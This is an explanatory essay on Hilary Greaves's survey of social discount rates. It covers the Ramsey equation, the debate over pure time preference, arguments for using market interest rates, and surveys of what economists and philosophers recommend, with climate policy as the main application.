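# Hilary Greaves's survey of discounting and what it implies for the long-term future

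## What does the survey cover, and how does the Ramsey equation produce a discount rate?

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than an equal one today. Governments do it when they appraise projects whose costs and benefits come at different dates, such as a flood barrier that takes ten years to build and then protects a city for a century. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight falls. It determines which long-term projects look worth their cost, and economists disagree about it by several percentage points.

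The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed that disagreement in *Discounting for Public Policy*, published in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2017. She wrote for economists who want to know which ethical assumptions their figures rest on, and for philosophers who want to engage with the economists' methods. Most of the work she covers is by economists. She titled an earlier draft *Discounting for climate change: A critical survey*, and climate change is still the main application in the published version.

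Greaves endorses no particular discount rate, but she does take a side on how to arrange the debate. She first asks what makes one course of history better than another, and then asks when market interest rates would give the same answer. Some economists would instead begin by choosing between ethical argument and market rates.

### The value function

A value function is a rule that gives each possible course of history a number, higher when the history is better. Since nobody knows exactly what a policy will lead to, the planner in this framework prefers the policy with the highest expected number. Most of the literature on discounting uses this function:

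V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is average consumption per person at time t. Consumption is a single index of the goods a person uses, including goods without a market price, such as clean air. The utility function u converts consumption into well-being, N(t) is the number of people alive, and Δ(t) is the weight on well-being at time t. The integral adds up weighted well-being across all times. The formula doesn't require giving less weight to the well-being of later people, because Δ(t) could equal 1 at every time.

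Greaves derives this formula through a series of simplifying assumptions. She starts from the sum of every individual's well-being at every moment. She then assumes that consumption alone determines well-being and that everyone has the same utility function. Finally, she follows the literature in assuming that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount, a simplification she describes as "by any standards far from innocuous".

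Adding up well-being is contested because it treats an extra unit of well-being as equally valuable whether a happy or a miserable person gets it. Prioritarians reject this, holding that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. The dispute matters less for discounting than one might expect. Greaves shows that if prioritarians apply their extra weighting to well-being at each moment, they get an equation of the same form, with a more sharply curved function in place of u. Egalitarian views, which compare people's levels of well-being with one another, complicate the mathematics more.

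The framework also leaves out animals, any value nature has in itself, and the rights of future people. It ranks outcomes but doesn't settle what anyone must do about them. Someone could accept V as the right measure of how good a history is and still think parents may favour their own children.

### The discount factor and the discount rate

Suppose a project reduces consumption today and yields one extra unit of consumption at time t. The discount factor, R(t), is the most consumption worth giving up today for that extra unit. If R is 0.3 for a date fifty years away, it is worth giving up at most 0.3 units today to gain one unit then.

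The discount rate r is the proportional rate at which R falls:

r = −(1/R) · dR/dt

When r is constant, R(t) = e^(−rt). Because time is in the exponent, small differences in the rate have very large effects over long periods. A benefit of £1 million a century from now is worth about £135,000 today at 2% and about £2,500 at 6%, a ratio of about 54. With annual instead of continuous compounding, the ratio is about 47. At 3%, the discount factor is about 0.05 after one century and 0.0025 after two.

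### Deriving the Ramsey equation

The value function determines the discount factor R(t), because R(t) is the value of one more unit of consumption at time t divided by the value of one more unit now.

Take one extra unit at time t and share it among the N(t) people then alive. Each gets 1/N(t) of a unit, and each gains that fraction of u′(c), the extra utility that a whole extra unit would bring. Adding the gains over N(t) people cancels the population. What remains is Δ(t) · u′(c(t)), so

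R(t) = Δ(t) · u′(c(t)) / [Δ(0) · u′(c(0))]

The proportional rate at which a product falls is the sum of the proportional rates at which its factors fall. Two of the factors here change over time.

- The weight Δ falls at a rate δ = −(dΔ/dt)/Δ. This is the rate of pure time preference: the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later.
- Marginal utility u′ falls as people get richer. The consumption elasticity of utility, η = −c · u″/u′, is the percentage by which u′ drops when consumption rises by 1%. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, then u′ falls at a rate of η times g.

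Together they give the Ramsey equation, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

For example, Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, took δ as 0.1%, η as 1 and g as 1.3%, which makes r 1.4%. After a century of such growth, people would be about 3.7 times as rich as now, so with η at 1 an extra unit of consumption would do them about 27% as much good as it would now. The δ of 0.1% reduces that by about a tenth, giving a discount factor of about 0.25. Nearly all of Stern's discounting therefore comes from the expectation that later people will be richer. If he had expected consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the same equation would have given a rate of −0.9%, and future goods would have counted for more than present ones.

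Strictly, the equation applies to a marginal project, one too small to change the overall path of consumption noticeably.

### What η measures

Estimating the growth rate is a forecasting problem, and choosing δ is a question about the ethics of time. η is harder to classify because it has three roles in the standard model. Economists usually assume that η is the same at every level of consumption, so that marginal utility is c^(−η). Someone who is twice as rich then gets half as much utility from an extra pound if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

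The parameter η reflects a planner's aversion to risk. In Greaves's example, the choice is between a sure $100 and an even chance of $50 or $150. A planner with η at 1 would value the gamble the same as a sure $87, and one with η at 2 would value it the same as a sure $75. η also determines how much the planner dislikes inequality among people alive at the same time, since a higher η makes a transfer from rich to poor more valuable, and how much she dislikes inequality between generations. Only this last role appears in the Ramsey equation. When later people are richer, a planner who strongly dislikes inequality will be reluctant to take from the present to give to them, so her discount rate will be high.

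A thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun offers a way to find one's own η. Money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and one decides how much can leak before the transfer stops being an improvement. In Greaves's version, one person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. The transfer takes £40,000 from the richer person, but only £10,000 reaches the poorer one, which leaves them with £60,000 and £30,000. Someone who judges the two situations equally good has an η of about 1.2. The value must lie between 1 and 2, because the original situation is better when η is 1, where the larger product of the two incomes determines the better situation, and the transfer is better when η is 2.

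A simple formula works for very small transfers, but Greaves warns against applying it to larger ones. In this example, it would give an η of about 0.86 instead of 1.2, which would change the discount rate by more than half a percentage point when growth is 2%.

Other economists have tried to estimate η from behaviour. Greaves reports estimates between 2 and 4 from the insurance people buy, and about 2 from a questionnaire on inequality in which people chose on behalf of imagined grandchildren. British income tax implied a value of 1.97 in 1973–4, assuming the government meant every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility, and between 1.3 and 1.4 by the late 1990s. That drop is a reason for caution, because it suggests the method reflects what the governments of the day chose, which is weak evidence of what they ought to have chosen.

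The three roles can also conflict. In the Ramsey equation, a higher η weakens the case for spending on climate policy, because the beneficiaries will on average be richer than those who pay. But a higher η also gives more weight to future people who will be poor, and to possible futures in which everyone is poor, so in a full calculation it could strengthen or weaken the case overall. Some economists have built models with a separate parameter for each kind of aversion, so that a planner can be mildly averse to risk but strongly averse to inequality. Greaves notes an opposing argument from the economist John Harsanyi, that attitudes to risk and to inequality are too closely linked for rational people to vary them independently.

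### The rates in use

The table gives the inputs that three economists and two governments have used. The government rates apply to the first 30 years of a project. The last column gives the present value of £100 due in 30 years at each rate, using continuous compounding.

| | δ (%) | η | g (%) | r (%) | £100 in 30 years is worth now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2007 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | £66 |
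| UK Green Book, 2003 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | £35 |
| French Lebègue report, 2005 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | £30 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | £22 |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | £17 |

Greaves's draft prints a rate of 4.5% for the Green Book, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, but the figure should be 3.5%. The inputs in the same row give 3.5%, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gets the same result from them. The δ column includes both pure time preference and the risk of catastrophe. *Discounting* splits its δ of 1.5% into 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophe risk. Stern set pure time preference at zero, and his 0.1% is an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out.

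Similar discount rates can come from very different ethical views. The French rate combines no time preference with a strong aversion to inequality between generations, while the British rate includes substantial time preference and a weaker aversion to inequality. The two rates differ by half a percentage point. If growth stopped, the French rate would fall to zero and the British rate to 1.5%.

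Growth and η account for most of the gap between Stern's discount rate and that of William Nordhaus, the American economist who became his best-known critic. Together they contribute 2.7 of the 3.6 percentage points. Impatience (δ), the more obvious source, contributes the other 0.9. Nordhaus defends his total mainly by pointing to market returns, so the breakdown matters less to him than to Stern.

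Britain has since lowered its rate. HM Treasury commissioned a review from two economists, Freeman and Groom, whose *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) cut g to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and kept pure time preference at 0.5%. They then subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which left 1.875%. After comparing this with other evidence, they settled on 2%, then added one percentage point for the riskiness of ordinary public projects, giving a headline rate of 3%. The government adopted that rate, according to the University of York (2026), and HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* (2013) in October 2026 to reflect changes to its approach to discounting. Freeman and Groom use the Ramsey equation for their main estimate but advise against taking it too literally.

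### What a single rate hides

The growth term assumes that whoever benefits later will be richer than whoever pays now. For climate policy this is doubtful, even if average consumption keeps rising. The costs of cutting emissions fall mostly on the rich of today, while many of the people the cuts protect will be poor. Greaves concludes that the right discount rate for such a policy is lower than average growth suggests, and may be negative.

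The value of a future benefit may have little to do with its date, as an example in Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (2017) shows. Tarsney compares giving a unit of consumption to someone in 50 years with giving it to someone else in 100 years. Both recipients will consume half as much as the giver, so with η at 1 the gift does either of them twice as much good as it would do the giver. The equivalent yearly discount rate is −1.4% for the gift in 50 years and −0.7% for the gift in 100. These rates differ only because the delays differ, while the gift's extra value comes entirely from the recipients' poverty, so an analyst would do better to look at that directly.

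Scarce goods cause a different problem. People a century from now may have far more manufactured goods than we do but far less unspoiled coastline. An extra stretch of coastline could then be worth more to them than to us, even though they are richer overall. Greaves says the correct procedure is to convert the future environmental benefit into consumption at its future relative price before discounting it. Analysts often mistakenly ask people today what they would pay for the benefit and discount the answer. If a good is worth £100 today, its relative value rises by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 3.5%, then receiving the good in a century has a present value of about £22. The mistaken method gives £3.

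British practice on health shows two ways to make the correction. HM Treasury discounted health effects at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, reasoning that an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as they grow richer. Freeman and Groom would discount health at the ordinary rate and let its monetary value rise by about 2% a year, which gives nearly the same result. They prefer this method for the environment as well, because it keeps one rate for all departments and makes the judgement about scarcity explicit.

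Tarsney thinks repairs of this kind are not enough for climate policy, and that analysts should stop using a discount rate there altogether. He lists seven conditions that would have to hold for ηg to measure a policy's effect on well-being, including uniform growth, equal consumption within each generation, stable relative prices and only marginal changes. He says none of these conditions has come close to holding anywhere for any significant length of time.

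His most telling example concerns early death. A person who would otherwise live to 100 on $50,000 a year loses a fifth of her lifetime consumption if she has only $40,000 a year, or if she keeps the $50,000 but dies at 80. But if $50,000 yields 100 units of well-being a year and $40,000 yields 90, the lower income reduces her lifetime well-being by a tenth, while the early death reduces it by a fifth. Diminishing returns reduce the harm of losing income but not of losing years, so they give no reason to discount future deaths as one would discount future income. Deaths are among the things people most fear from climate change.

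Some of Tarsney's seven conditions are stricter than the Ramsey equation needs. Growth does not have to be constant, since r can differ from year to year and the discount factor accumulates the yearly rates. Nor does η, which economists hold fixed for mathematical convenience. Inequality, relative prices and large changes are more serious problems, but they undermine only the shortcut from the value function to a single rate, not the value function itself. An analyst who distrusts the shortcut can restore separate people and separate goods to the function and use it to compare whole histories. Stern argues for comparing whole scenarios directly in some global analyses of climate policy. Greaves agrees that the discount rate is better suited to smaller decisions, such as a transport department's choice between two schemes, but she warns against making too much of the point. A direct comparison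 still needs values for δ and η and a forecast of growth. And if there is a single best level of emissions cuts, with value rising steadily up to it and falling beyond it, testing small changes to a proposed policy can show whether it cuts too much or too little, though not by how much. She leaves open whether climate change meets that condition. So she still sees a use for the standard framework in global climate policy, where Tarsney would discard the discount rate.

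Tarsney proposes instead to report the harms of climate change under separate headings for ordinary consumption, irreplaceable environmental goods, disease and displacement among the worst off, deaths, and the risk of global catastrophe. He would also separate harms to the rich from harms to the poor, and openly discuss how much people today can be asked to sacrifice for future generations. This would make the ethical choices easier to see, but a minister choosing between two policies would still have to decide how much lost income is acceptable to save a forest.

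## Should well-being count for less because it comes later?

Few people object to discounting goods on the ground that later people will be richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is more contentious because it reduces the weight of well-being itself. At a δ of 2% a year, a life beginning in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life beginning today, and one beginning in a century counts about a seventh as much. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, call this discrimination by date of birth.

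### The case for equal weight

The usual argument for setting δ at zero is impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in any year if the sufferer is equally deserving and has the same psychology and circumstances. Many economists treat this as an axiom. In 1928, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, also favours a δ of about zero, but says Ramsey was expressing a belief rather than giving an argument.

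Greaves's survey includes an argument against discounting well-being from the economist Tyler Cowen. It starts from the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose Sarah's life would contain 80 units of well-being if she lived now and 84 if she lived a hundred years later, and everyone else would fare equally well either way. By the Pareto principle, it is better for her to live later. But if well-being is discounted at a rate δ of 1% a year, her 84 units count for only about 31, so a planner who discounts would prefer the earlier life, which is worse for Sarah and better for nobody. Any δ above about 0.05% a year reverses the ranking here. A defender of discounting could restrict the Pareto principle to people who would live at the same date in both outcomes, but would then have to explain why an improvement in Sarah's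 life stops counting when she is born later.

The remaining argument is a dilemma about the past. If the weight on well-being falls steadily through all of time, past well-being counts for more than present well-being. With δ at 1% a year, a death a century ago was 2.7 times as bad as a death today, which hardly anyone believes. The alternative is to discount only well-being that is in the future for the person judging. The weight she gives to well-being at a particular time then changes as that time approaches, and she can foresee regretting her own decisions.

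Greaves illustrates this with a man called Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally, whichever day he eats it. He counts past and present enjoyment in full, but multiplies future enjoyment by 0.4 for each day of delay. On Monday he has to choose between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday.

| Day on which Ben judges | Value of one doughnut on Tuesday | Value of two doughnuts on Wednesday |
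|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 2 |

He chooses the single doughnut, still approves on Tuesday, and regrets it on Wednesday. He has learned nothing new in the meantime, and on Monday he could already predict the regret. (Greaves gives his discount rate as 60% a day, which has to mean that each day's delay removes 60% of the value. A continuous rate of 60% would leave about 55% of it after a day, and Ben would wait for the two doughnuts.)

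Greaves thinks this kind of inconsistency is arguably not very serious, because Ben never wants to reverse his choice while he still can. It would be worse if he made a plan on Monday knowing that on Tuesday he would try to undo it. Sarah's case is harder for a defender of discounting because it involves no change of mind.

### Partiality towards the present

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow accepts the argument from impartiality, that a disinterested spectator would treat all generations alike, but still defends a positive δ. He denies that people must always act as that spectator would wish. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he holds that each agent has obligations to herself as well as to others, and he treats each generation as an agent. On this view, a generation may give full weight to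 its own well-being and less to that of later generations.

Several philosophers, including Cowen and Derek Parfit, reply that Arrow's complaint is about obligation. Someone can believe that future well-being is as valuable as present well-being without believing that she must always produce as much value as possible. On this view, the value function should keep δ at zero, and a separate principle should determine how far people may favour themselves.

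A defender of Arrow can answer that he meant the function to rank policies by how advisable they are for the people now choosing, with their permitted partiality included, rather than by impartial value. δ then measures how far present people favour those nearer in time, rather than how much less a later benefit is worth. Sarah's case is direct evidence against treating later benefits as worth less, but not against this partiality, because the Pareto principle concerns which outcome is better. On this reading, though, a project that fails a cost-benefit test is only one that the present generation may decline, even though history might go better with it. And a permission to discount gives a government no reason to think it would be wrong to set δ at zero.

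Arrow's ethics also doesn't fit a constant δ. He suggests that each generation gives all later generations less weight than itself, but equal weight to one another. With a constant δ of 1%, people two centuries away count for only 37% as much as people one century away. Arrow connects the two by treating saving as a game between generations. No generation controls what its successors will do with the capital it leaves them, and each knows that the next will favour itself. Under certain assumptions, the economy follows roughly the path it would if everyone discounted at a constant rate. This predicts how generations that favour themselves will behave, but it doesn't show that a planner ought to adopt the rate, especially as each of these generations would like its successors to treat one another equally.

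Dasgupta doubts that Arrow's approach belongs in public policy. As he understands it, agent-relative ethics concerns the demands people may make in their private lives, whereas climate change is a problem for the public as a whole. He wants a formula that discourages officials from letting personal interests affect their judgement.

Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, addresses this objection more directly than Arrow did. He examines "discounting for kinship", the idea that partiality between generations could justify a positive δ. He finds several limitations in this idea but argues that they largely disappear for decisions that concern the whole global community, such as those about climate change. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, summarises the view as holding that members of that community have a stronger duty to care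 for their closer kin than for their more distant descendants. Mogensen quotes Stern's earlier description of partiality as the only ethical argument for a positive δ "that has some traction".

Kinship strengthens Arrow's case in two ways. It gives a whole generation a shared reason for partiality, and it gives a reason to put less and less weight on the well-being of successive generations, because descendants become more distant with each one. But it doesn't supply a discount rate. And because date matters here only as a stand-in for closeness of descent, kinship gives no reason to discount the well-being that people alive today will have when they are older.

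Lloyd defends a bolder view, Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time matters in itself and always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. On this view, people are sometimes required to save a smaller number who are nearer in time rather than a larger number who are further away. Lloyd distinguishes this from the weaker claim that favouring people nearer in time is sometimes permissible. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher wrote in 2017 that he was somewhat attracted to the weaker claim, but he did not defend it.

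Lloyd's main case involves a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker. One missile will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and another will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of a different town in seventy years. She can disable only one of them. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000. This preference only requires a δ above about 0.26% a year, the rate at which the two choices are equal. With δ at 2%, she should save the 5,000 even if the later missile would kill 20,000.

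Lloyd also answers Ramsey's remark about weakness of imagination. People may neglect their own old age because they cannot picture it vividly, or do not want to. But they don't vividly picture 5,000 strangers today either, and Lloyd stipulates that the two towns are very similar. If people still favour the earlier town, poor imagination is not an obvious explanation.

Lloyd is less successful in showing that most people agree with him. Critics of discounting often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of respondents judged a death next year and a death in a century equally bad. Lloyd replies that this is a judgement about how bad the deaths are, not about which one people have a stronger duty to prevent. He adds that the median respondent in the same survey thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to match one that saved 100 this year, which implies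 a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. But Frederick suspected that respondents took the question as a hint about how to answer, and that they doubted whether the later lives would be saved. Either would produce the same figure even if respondents had no time preference.

Lloyd explains why nearness in time might matter by comparing it to the relationships that give people special obligations to family, friends and fellow citizens. The comparison helps answer the objection that dates are as irrelevant as race or sex, since most people accept that some relationships strengthen duties. The dispute is over whether nearness in time is that kind of relationship. Lloyd also holds that the weight on future people must level off above zero, however distant they are. With a constant δ of 2%, one death today would outweigh more than 400 million deaths in a thousand years, yet no one thinks a friend's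 death outweighs the deaths of 400 million strangers. So if Lloyd is right, the usual formula with a constant δ is still wrong.

If the weight on well-being levels off over time, the problem of changing one's mind returns in a more serious form than Ben's. Today, people living in 500 years and people living in 530 years count nearly the same. In 500 years, the people then alive will count for more than those living 30 years later. A planner can therefore expect her successors to overturn a plan that she now thinks best. Lloyd defends his discount function against this objection, which doesn't arise for decisions about the future under the usual constant-rate formula.

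### How much saving would equal weight require?

Arrow also argues that giving later well-being equal weight would demand too much of the present generation. Investment makes resources grow, so giving something up today can provide a larger benefit later. If later benefits count in full, it may be best to save a very large share of income.

The simplest model makes this precise. Population is constant, and wealth K produces an income of RK a year, where R is a constant return (and not the discount factor R(t) used earlier). Whatever people do not consume adds to their wealth. On the best possible path, the discount rate from the Ramsey equation must equal the return on capital. If it were lower than the return, saving a little more would be an improvement, and if it were higher, saving a little less would be. So

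δ + ηg = R, and therefore g = (R − δ)/η

Wealth grows at the same rate as consumption, which means that people add gK to it each year. Dividing this by their income, RK, gives the optimal saving rate:

s = g/R = (1 − δ/R)/η

The optimal saving rate is 1/η when δ is zero, whatever the return on capital. People should then save two thirds of their income if η is 1.5, and one third if η is 3. The table shows the rates when the return on capital is 4%.

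| η | Saving rate, δ = 0 | Saving rate, δ = 1% | Saving rate, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no best rate | 75% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 17% |

When η is 1 and δ is zero, the formula gives a savings rate of 100%. People would never consume anything, which is the worst possible result, so there is no best savings rate.

Arrow uses this model with δ at zero and η above 1. He cites estimates that η is 1.5 or less, so the model's saving rate is two thirds or more, which he calls "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". The people making the sacrifice would also be much poorer than those who gained from it. With a 4% return and a saving rate of two thirds, consumption grows by 2.7% a year and is 14 times as high after a century. Greaves notes that the objection is stronger than the familiar complaint that utilitarians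 ask the rich to give away too much to the poor, because here the poor are giving to the rich.

Arrow concludes that δ must be positive and tentatively suggests about 1%. With η at 1.5 and growth of 2%, that gives a discount rate of about 4%. But if capital also earns 4%, the optimal saving rate is still half of income, and lowering it to a quarter would require a δ of 2.5%. Anyone who finds a saving rate of two thirds incredible will probably find one half too high as well, so the argument either supports a much higher δ than Arrow's or shows that something else in the model is wrong.

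Dasgupta thinks the mistake is in η. He uses the same model to criticise Stern, whose δ of 0.1% and η of 1 imply a saving rate of 97% when capital earns 4%. If δ stays at 0.1% and η rises to 2, 3 or 4, the rate falls to about 49%, 32% or 24%. A higher η reduces saving because later people will be richer, which is why the sacrifice looks excessive. A higher δ would also reduce saving, but by favouring people who happen to live earlier. When Stern objected that the model was very artificial, Dasgupta agreed, but said that in the large climate models it is impossible to see which assumption produces a result.

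The same η also determines how to weigh losses to richer and poorer people alive today, and a higher value gives more weight to the poor. Dasgupta compares someone who lives on $360 a year with someone who lives on $36,000. With η at 2, a 1% loss to the poorer person is as bad as a 50% loss to the richer one. With η at 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss. He doubts that this comparison is a good test, because people's views about transfers also reflect worries about incentives. But a planner who adopts his η for the sake of future generations still has to accept what it implies for people alive today.

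The conclusion also depends on whether technical progress will make later people richer without any saving by the present generation. If it will, the optimal saving rate is lower. Dasgupta assumes no such progress because he counts skills, health and natural resources as capital too. His saving rates therefore include spending on schools and hospitals, so a rate of 32% is less extreme than it would be for financial saving alone.

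The objection therefore gives good grounds for rejecting a δ near zero combined with an η near 1, but it doesn't show that δ is the number to change. Someone could also keep both numbers and say that saving two thirds of income would be best but is not a duty, which is how Cowen and Parfit replied to Arrow's argument from partiality. By 2007 Arrow himself thought the dispute mattered less for climate policy than many economists assumed. Chichilnisky and colleagues quote his view that the case for limiting carbon dioxide held whatever one thought about δ.

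### Infinite futures

If there will be infinitely many generations, adding up their well-being without discounting may give no useful answer. The total is infinite whether every generation has one unit of well-being or two. A positive δ makes the total finite, provided that no generation's well-being exceeds some fixed limit.

Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that the difficulty arises even without adding up well-being. He considered rankings of infinite histories that meet two conditions. The first, the Pareto principle, is that a history ranks higher if some generation is better off and none is worse off. The second, continuity, is that very small changes in well-being do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. He found that any such ranking must show some impatience. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no ranking can meet both conditions and also be impartial between every two generations.

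Arrow found this a "crushing answer" to the supporters of equal weight, and gave an example. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation, forever. Its loss is finite, while the undiscounted gains add up to infinity, so it should keep investing until it has almost nothing left.

There are several ways to avoid this conclusion without discounting. Lars Svensson questioned the continuity condition and proved that a complete ranking can treat all generations equally while meeting Koopmans's and Diamond's other conditions. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that humanity will not last forever. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and each person's well-being has an upper and a lower limit, then the expected total is finite without any pure time preference. Generations then count for less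 only to the extent that they are less likely to exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues also argue that Koopmans was originally writing about a single consumer's choices, and report that Diamond does not think such results should decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

More recently, Nakamura (2026) gave up part of the Pareto principle instead. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* ranks histories by their long-run average well-being, the value that the average over the first T generations approaches as T grows. Swapping any two generations doesn't change this value, so the ranking is impartial. It is also continuous. The ranking avoids Diamond's result because the weakened Pareto principle requires a history to rank higher only when every generation is better off by at least some fixed amount.

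That is a large concession, because no finite number of generations affects an infinite average. A thousand generations could live in misery without lowering a history's rank, as long as later generations were unaffected. Some histories also have no long-run average. If good and bad periods alternate and each lasts twice as long as the one before, the average keeps rising and falling forever. Nakamura extends the ranking to such cases, but the criterion would still be little help to a government deciding whether to build a flood barrier, because it ignores everyone the barrier will protect.

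Dasgupta replies that Koopmans's conditions require a positive δ but put no lower limit on it, so a planner could satisfy them with a rate far too small to affect any real decision. Greaves calls this perhaps the most powerful response for practical purposes, and suggests 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year as a rate consistent with the theorems. Arrow's 1% therefore has to rest on partiality or on the burden of saving. The one other argument for a positive δ that Greaves considers is that a government should discount future well-being because its citizens do, which is close to the democratic case for using market interest rates.

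## Should governments take the rate from markets, and what does uncertainty do to it?

The argument over market rates became prominent when Stern published his review in 2007. A £1 million benefit received in 100 years is worth about £247,000 today at Stern's rate of 1.4%, but only about £6,700 at Nordhaus's 5%. Stern concluded that large and immediate cuts in emissions were worth their cost, whereas Nordhaus favoured modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Critics soon pointed out that almost all of this difference came from the discount rate.

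Nordhaus thought Stern did not need to choose a rate on ethical grounds, because anyone could observe it in the market. He identified it with the real return on capital, the yearly return on investments after inflation, and cited figures of around 6%. Even if the return were only 4%, he argued, Stern's inputs could not all be right. With growth at 1.3%, δ would have to be 2.7% if η were 1, and η would have to be 3 if δ were 0.1%.

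But an observed return doesn't show how much weight a government ought to give to later benefits. That takes a further argument, and Greaves distinguishes two, one about what else the money could achieve and one about democracy.

### The return on capital

Suppose a climate project would turn £1 million today into £20 million a century from now, a return of 3% a year. At Stern's rate, about £4 million would be enough to justify the investment. But if other investments return 5%, the same money could grow to £148 million. Defenders of market rates conclude that the government should invest in those instead. Bjørn Lomborg made a similar argument in 2001, saying that development projects in poor countries offered higher returns than cutting emissions.

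Greaves replies that a project can be better than consuming the money now and still be worse than another investment. The Ramsey rate is the right one for testing whether the project is better than consuming now. The economists Goulder and Williams use the return on capital for a separate purpose, to test whether the people who gain from a project could compensate those who lose.

As in Arrow's savings model, a return of 5% alongside a Ramsey rate of 1.4% means that society is investing too little. Greaves therefore suggests reversing Nordhaus's complaint and faulting market rates when they differ from the rate that the right ethical and factual inputs produce. Market prices also omit side effects. A factory might earn its owner 6% a year while its pollution costs the neighbours the equivalent of 2%, so society's return is 4%. Greaves calls it "wildly implausible" to assume that private and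 social returns are equal.

The best reply for the market side is that the climate project may crowd out other investment. If its money would come from investments earning 5%, future people would be worse off with the project than without it, however much the government cares about them. This depends on where the money comes from and what its owners would have done with the returns. *Circular A-4*, an article on the American government's 2023 guidance for regulators, describes a method that accounts for this, called the shadow price of capital. Analysts value each pound of lost investment by the later consumption it would have produced, then discount all consumption at the same rate.

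In the example, a pound left to grow at 5% for a century is worth about £37 today at Stern's rate, and the climate project's benefit is worth about £5 million. The project then passes only if less than about 11% of its cost comes from investments of that kind. But if the owners would have spent the 5% return each year and kept only the original capital invested, a pound of lost investment is worth about £2.90, and the project passes even if all its money comes from investment. So the market side's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people reinvest their returns for a century.

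The choice of market return also matters, because returns on productive capital include a reward for bearing risk. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, cite average real returns between 1900 and 2016 of about 1.8% on government bonds and 0.8% on short-term government bills. Freeman and Groom think economists have overstated the divide between market rates and rates based on social welfare. They report that British inflation-linked bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, close to the 1.875% they derived from the Ramsey equation. Much of the gap between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's 6% may therefore be a premium for risk. Whether a climate project should carry such a premium depends on whether its benefits are greatest when people are rich or when they are poor.

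### The argument from democracy

The interest rate on loans reflects how much extra consumption people require later in return for giving some up now. One argument for using market rates is that a democratic government should make the same trade-off as the public. Nordhaus accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner", and the economist Martin Weitzman accused Stern of paternalism.

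Greaves has several replies. Someone who borrows at 8% for a holiday, and will repay the loan herself, reveals something about how she treats her own future, but nothing about how much the well-being of people born after her death should count. Most theorists also think it is irrational to discount one's own future well-being. If her impatience is irrational in this way, even a government that cares only about its present citizens may have no reason to copy it.

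A defender of market rates can answer that future people cannot vote under any procedure, so someone alive now has to decide for them. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin called it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Arthur Pigou had described the government three decades earlier as a trustee for unborn generations as well as the present one. Someone who agrees with Marglin can reply that calling an economist a trustee does not give her a mandate to override the voters.

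But accepting Marglin's axiom doesn't commit anyone to market rates. A person may be willing to pay a tax for a flood barrier that will protect later generations if everyone else pays too, yet see no point in saving for strangers on her own. Her savings then understate how much she wants her government to do for future people. Cowen, Parfit and the philosopher John Broome also argue that a report like Stern's is a contribution to public debate, which voters can accept or reject. If an elected government adopts a low rate after such a debate, it doesn't seem to have overruled its voters.

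### What experts recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues asked 627 people who had published relevant work in leading economics journals since 2000 to advise on public projects with effects more than a century away. They asked about growth, δ, η, the risk-free interest rate, the recommended discount rate and the range of rates each person could accept. They also asked how to divide 100% of the weight between ethical considerations and forecasts of market returns. Of the 197 people who replied, 185 gave numbers.

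In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to the 46 philosophers they found who had written on discounting. Of these, 29 replied and 15 gave at least some numbers.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Recommended discount rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
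| δ, median | 0.5% | 0% |
| δ, mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Share choosing δ = 0 | 25% | 64% |
| Weight on ethical considerations, mean | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Could accept a discount rate of 2% | 77% | all but one |

The economists' recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10%, and their values of δ from 0 to 8%. Even so, 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. When Weitzman surveyed more than 2,000 economists for a 2001 paper, their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%.

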